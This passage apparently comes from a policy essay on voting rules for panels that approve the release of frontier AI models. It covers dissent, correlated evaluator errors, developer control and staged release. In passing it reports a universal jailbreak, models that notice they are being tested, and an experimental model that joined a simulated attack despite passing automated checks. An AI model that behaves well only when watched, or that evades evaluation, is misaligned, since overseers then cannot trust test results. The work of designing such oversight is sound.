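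Members may also disagree about *L* without noticing. With six positive results and three negative ones, the odds are 12.7 to 1 that the model is safe. A member who thinks a wrong approval is ten times as bad as a wrong refusal should approve, while one who thinks it is twenty times as bad should refuse. Their votes would look like a disagreement about the tests. If the panel sets its quorum before it sees any results, members can argue openly about how much worse a wrong approval would be.

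The number of negatives that should lead the panel to refuse also depends on the starting odds. If earlier models in the same line make this one 90 percent likely to be safe, then at *L* = 100 the panel should refuse only if there are at least four negatives, instead of two. The developer will usually argue for favorable starting odds, which is another reason to settle them beforehand.

### For and against dissent that doesn't block

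The best argument for non-blocking dissent is that unanimity forces members with partial doubts to either vote yes or block the proposal, which led groups in the Bonn experiment to reject most good proposals. If members can vote no without blocking, the panel gets the number it needs for the table above.

Real evaluators often reach conclusions that fit neither a yes nor a block, as METR's reviews of several Anthropic risk reports show. A vote tally would have left out most of what METR concluded. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by the model Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but doubted that the company's tests for misaligned behavior were sensitive enough. In May, reviewing a section on AI that automates research, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. According to METR's *Review of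 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the risk from the models in question was low, but they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

METR published these objections without having a vote, which weakens the case for a special ballot option because written reasons alone can make a doubt public. With a vote, though, enough doubts could stop the release.

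The main argument against non-blocking dissent is that members might record a concern, feel they have done their duty, and let a dangerous model through. Suppose every member with a negative test abstains and every member with a positive test votes yes. Under a simple majority or unanimity with non-blocking abstention, the panel then approves 96 percent of dangerous models, because one mistaken positive test is enough for approval. Requiring a fixed quorum of yes votes prevents this.

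OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows how a recorded doubt can fail to delay a model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a technique that broadly defeats a model's safeguards, after six hours of expert testing. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final version's safeguards, and the company released the model anyway. The article acknowledges that the fix may have worked. In a panel using a simple majority, an evaluator in the institute's position would probably have abstained, and its lack of evidence would not have counted toward the result.

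A panel could reduce this danger by attaching consequences to dissent:

- **Reasons.** Each dissenter describes the finding and how to reproduce it, so that colleagues can check it before they vote. This takes time, and some findings are too sensitive to publish in full.
- **Conditions.** Two dissents about the same safeguard could oblige the developer to repair it. An evaluator must then test the repaired version, or the developer will be judging its own work, as with GPT-5.5.
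- **A second review.** At *L* = 20, three negatives out of nine should stop a release, but only just. One further independent positive test would raise the odds of safety from 12.7 to 29.6 to 1, enough to approve. One further negative would lower them to 5.4 to 1.

Members could abuse a second review to delay a competitor. Limiting each finding to one review would reduce the damage, though a determined member could keep producing new findings.

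The veto needs a different safeguard, because a member can use it alone. The panel could allow a veto only for listed findings that would each outweigh eight positive results, such as a reproducible way around the protections against helping someone build a biological weapon. A list would make it harder to veto for commercial reasons, and it might encourage hesitant members to act. Nearly one in six of the Bonn subjects with decisive evidence failed to veto. But any list will leave out hazards that nobody foresaw, so a member who found one could instead be allowed to pause the release for a few weeks while another evaluator tries to reproduce the finding.

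### When evaluators share blind spots

The table of loss ratios counts nine positive tests as nine separate pieces of evidence. The tests are weaker evidence if the evaluators make the same mistakes, and their use of similar methods is one reason to expect that. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes how nine countries and the European Union are developing common approaches to evaluation.

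Shared methods make results easier to compare, but an error in one affects everyone who uses it. AI auditing is still far from uniform, though. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys that found auditors lacked shared standards and tools.

All five evaluators could make the same mistake and pass a model that behaves well only during tests, because some models can tell when they are being tested. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model mentioned being under evaluation in 2 percent of cases early in one stage of training and in more than 20 percent later. The paper also describes an experimental Anthropic model that readily joined a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, although the company's automated tests had not detected severe misalignment in it.

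The closest measurements of shared error come from panels of AI models that judge text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families classify the relationship between pairs of sentences, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *r* is the average correlation between the errors of *n* judges, the panel is worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

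independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent.

Other panels had similar problems. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data, 21 judges were equivalent to 2.6. Its judges' errors were more correlated within a model family (0.53) than across families (0.34), which suggests that mixing families helps. But Kohli found only a small difference, and choosing the best judge from each family made the panel slightly less independent.

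Classifying sentences is very different from testing a model for dangerous behavior, and people's errors may overlap less. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. But human evaluators also rely on AI. Charnock and colleagues note that METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had to leave much of their analysis of the Hugging Face attack to AI agents that were often unreliable. Two evaluators who use the same model to read test transcripts could miss the same warning sign.

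A rough correction for the approval panel multiplies the exponent 9 − 2*k* by the number of effective votes and divides by nine. The correction is exact for equally correlated measurements with normally distributed errors, and approximate for tests that give only a positive or negative result.

| *L* | Nine independent tests | Nine tests worth 4 | Nine tests worth 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refuse from 5 negatives | 5 | 5 |
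| 10 | 4 | 2 | refuse even with none |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | refuse even with none |
| 100 | 2 | refuse even with none | refuse even with none |
| 400 | 1 | refuse even with none | refuse even with none |

The threshold stays the same when the two errors are equally bad. Otherwise, correlation greatly weakens the evidence from a unanimous vote. Nine independent positive results make the model about 2,050 times as likely to be safe as dangerous, but if they are equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes, the odds are about 6 to 1. Adding members would hardly help, because at a correlation of 0.39 a panel of any size provides no more evidence than 2.6 independent members. To approve a model at high values of *L*, a panel needs a different kind of test.

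Majority with veto also loses much of its advantage over unanimity, because it works by adding up separate evidence. A single strong negative finding, however, can more easily decide the outcome, because the eight positive results against it count for less. The panel should therefore pay particular attention to a dissenter who used a different method, which requires members to explain their votes.

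### Who controls access, pay and time

Evaluators might also err in the same direction because they depend on the same company. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays for it, and what the public learns.

The developer could use this control to exploit a counting rule. Suppose four members of the panel would vote yes and five would vote no. If the developer withholds key data from two of the five and they abstain for lack of evidence, the release passes a simple majority by four to three. Under an approval quorum of five yes votes, the release fails whether or not those two abstain. An approval quorum is therefore safer than a simple majority as long as the developer decides what evaluators can see.

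Even an evaluator with good access may be unable to share what it learned. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. Both concerns are about publication, so neither would prevent a panel from letting its regulators read the evidence in confidence.

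Control over publication has varied between evaluations. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) published about GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over embedded evaluators in early October (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. Within days, METR had an agreement to publish without Anthropic's approval.

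Evaluators can also depend financially on the companies they evaluate. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* page acknowledges that companies have provided access and tokens, the units they use to measure use of their models. Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already run a joint business group. None of this shows that either evaluator has softened a finding, and METR's published criticism is evidence that it can disagree with a company it depends on.

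To loosen these ties, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that the leading developers would finance together. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists other proposals, such as having a regulator rotate evaluators among companies and giving evaluators a legal right to publish critical findings. The drawback of rotation is that each new team has to learn the company's systems.

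Evaluators also have little time. For its September summary on Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tested the model through an interface that Anthropic opened for ten business days. Charnock and colleagues report that one person carried out METR's first embedded assessment at Anthropic in three weeks. After the Hugging Face attack, investigators spent six days on site at OpenAI and couldn't query the model involved.

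If rushing makes each test right only 60 percent of the time, a panel with *L* = 10 should refuse approval at two negatives instead of four. A developer that gives evaluators less time should therefore face a higher quorum. In practice, a short deadline may instead lead members to approve a model because they haven't had time to find problems.

### Ballots, conflicts of interest and publication

The ballot should use the labels "yes", "no" and "veto", which worked best in Bonn. An AI panel could add a fourth option, "could not assess", for members who lacked time or access. Like a "no", it would count as the absence of a "yes", but the minutes would report it separately. Readers could then distinguish an evaluator that found a problem from one that couldn't check.

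The developer's own vote is the clearest conflict of interest. If the panel requires six yes votes and the developer always votes yes, only five of the other eight members need to agree, and the share of dangerous models the panel approves rises from 2.5 to 5.8 percent. If the developer can present evidence but not vote, and the panel still requires six yes votes, the share falls to 1.1 percent. The panel would then refuse 45 percent of safe models, up from 19 percent when the developer votes, but the trade is worthwhile when *L* is 10.

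Evaluators' conflicts of interest are harder to remove because few people have the necessary expertise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts hold shares in the companies they might audit. It recommends that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company under audit and that everyone else disclose theirs. Excluding every member with a past connection to a developer could leave the panel with no one able to run the tests.

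Kalkar and colleagues describe how some states are starting to make the choice of evaluator independent of the developer. A California law of September 2026 lets a state agency designate verification organizations, though it doesn't require developers to use them. An Illinois law requires large developers to have independent audits every year from 2028. The approval panel could draw its members from an official list of such organizations, so that a developer couldn't replace an evaluator that had voted against it.

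Whether to publish votes depends partly on these conflicts, since public voting improved decisions in Mattozzi and Nakaguma's experiments only when members were strongly biased. An evaluator that needs the developer's cooperation next year might vote more leniently in public, but secret votes would make it harder for outsiders to notice that the evaluator had become too accommodating. The panel could publish votes with names and reasons after the decision, and note where a redaction removes evidence that mattered to a member's vote. This would work best if the developer couldn't retaliate by cutting off access.

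### Approving a release in stages

The panel could first approve a limited release to vetted users, then vote again on whether to release the system to everyone. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a favorable finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluator examined, and that verification should continue after deployment. They don't propose a voting rule, and how well one would work with staged approval remains untested.

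Suppose a wrong approval is ten times as bad as a wrong refusal for the limited release, and a hundred times as bad for the full release. With three negative results out of nine, the odds of safety are 12.7 to 1, so the panel should approve the limited release and refuse the full one. If three further independent tests during the limited release are all positive, the odds rise to 161 to 1, and the panel can approve the full release.

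A limited release reduces the harm from a mistake only if the developer can reverse the release. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone who has copied them can keep using the model. A staged release also would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during internal testing. The panel would have to vote before internal use as well to cover such risks.

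Each expansion of the release should need a new set of yes votes, so that an abstention doesn't help the developer. This gives evaluators more time to find problems that appear only in real use, but the requirement may become harder to enforce as the release grows. Once hospitals or companies depend on a model, halting the release is more disruptive than refusing it at the start would have been, and members who would have voted no then may no longer be able to justify doing so.
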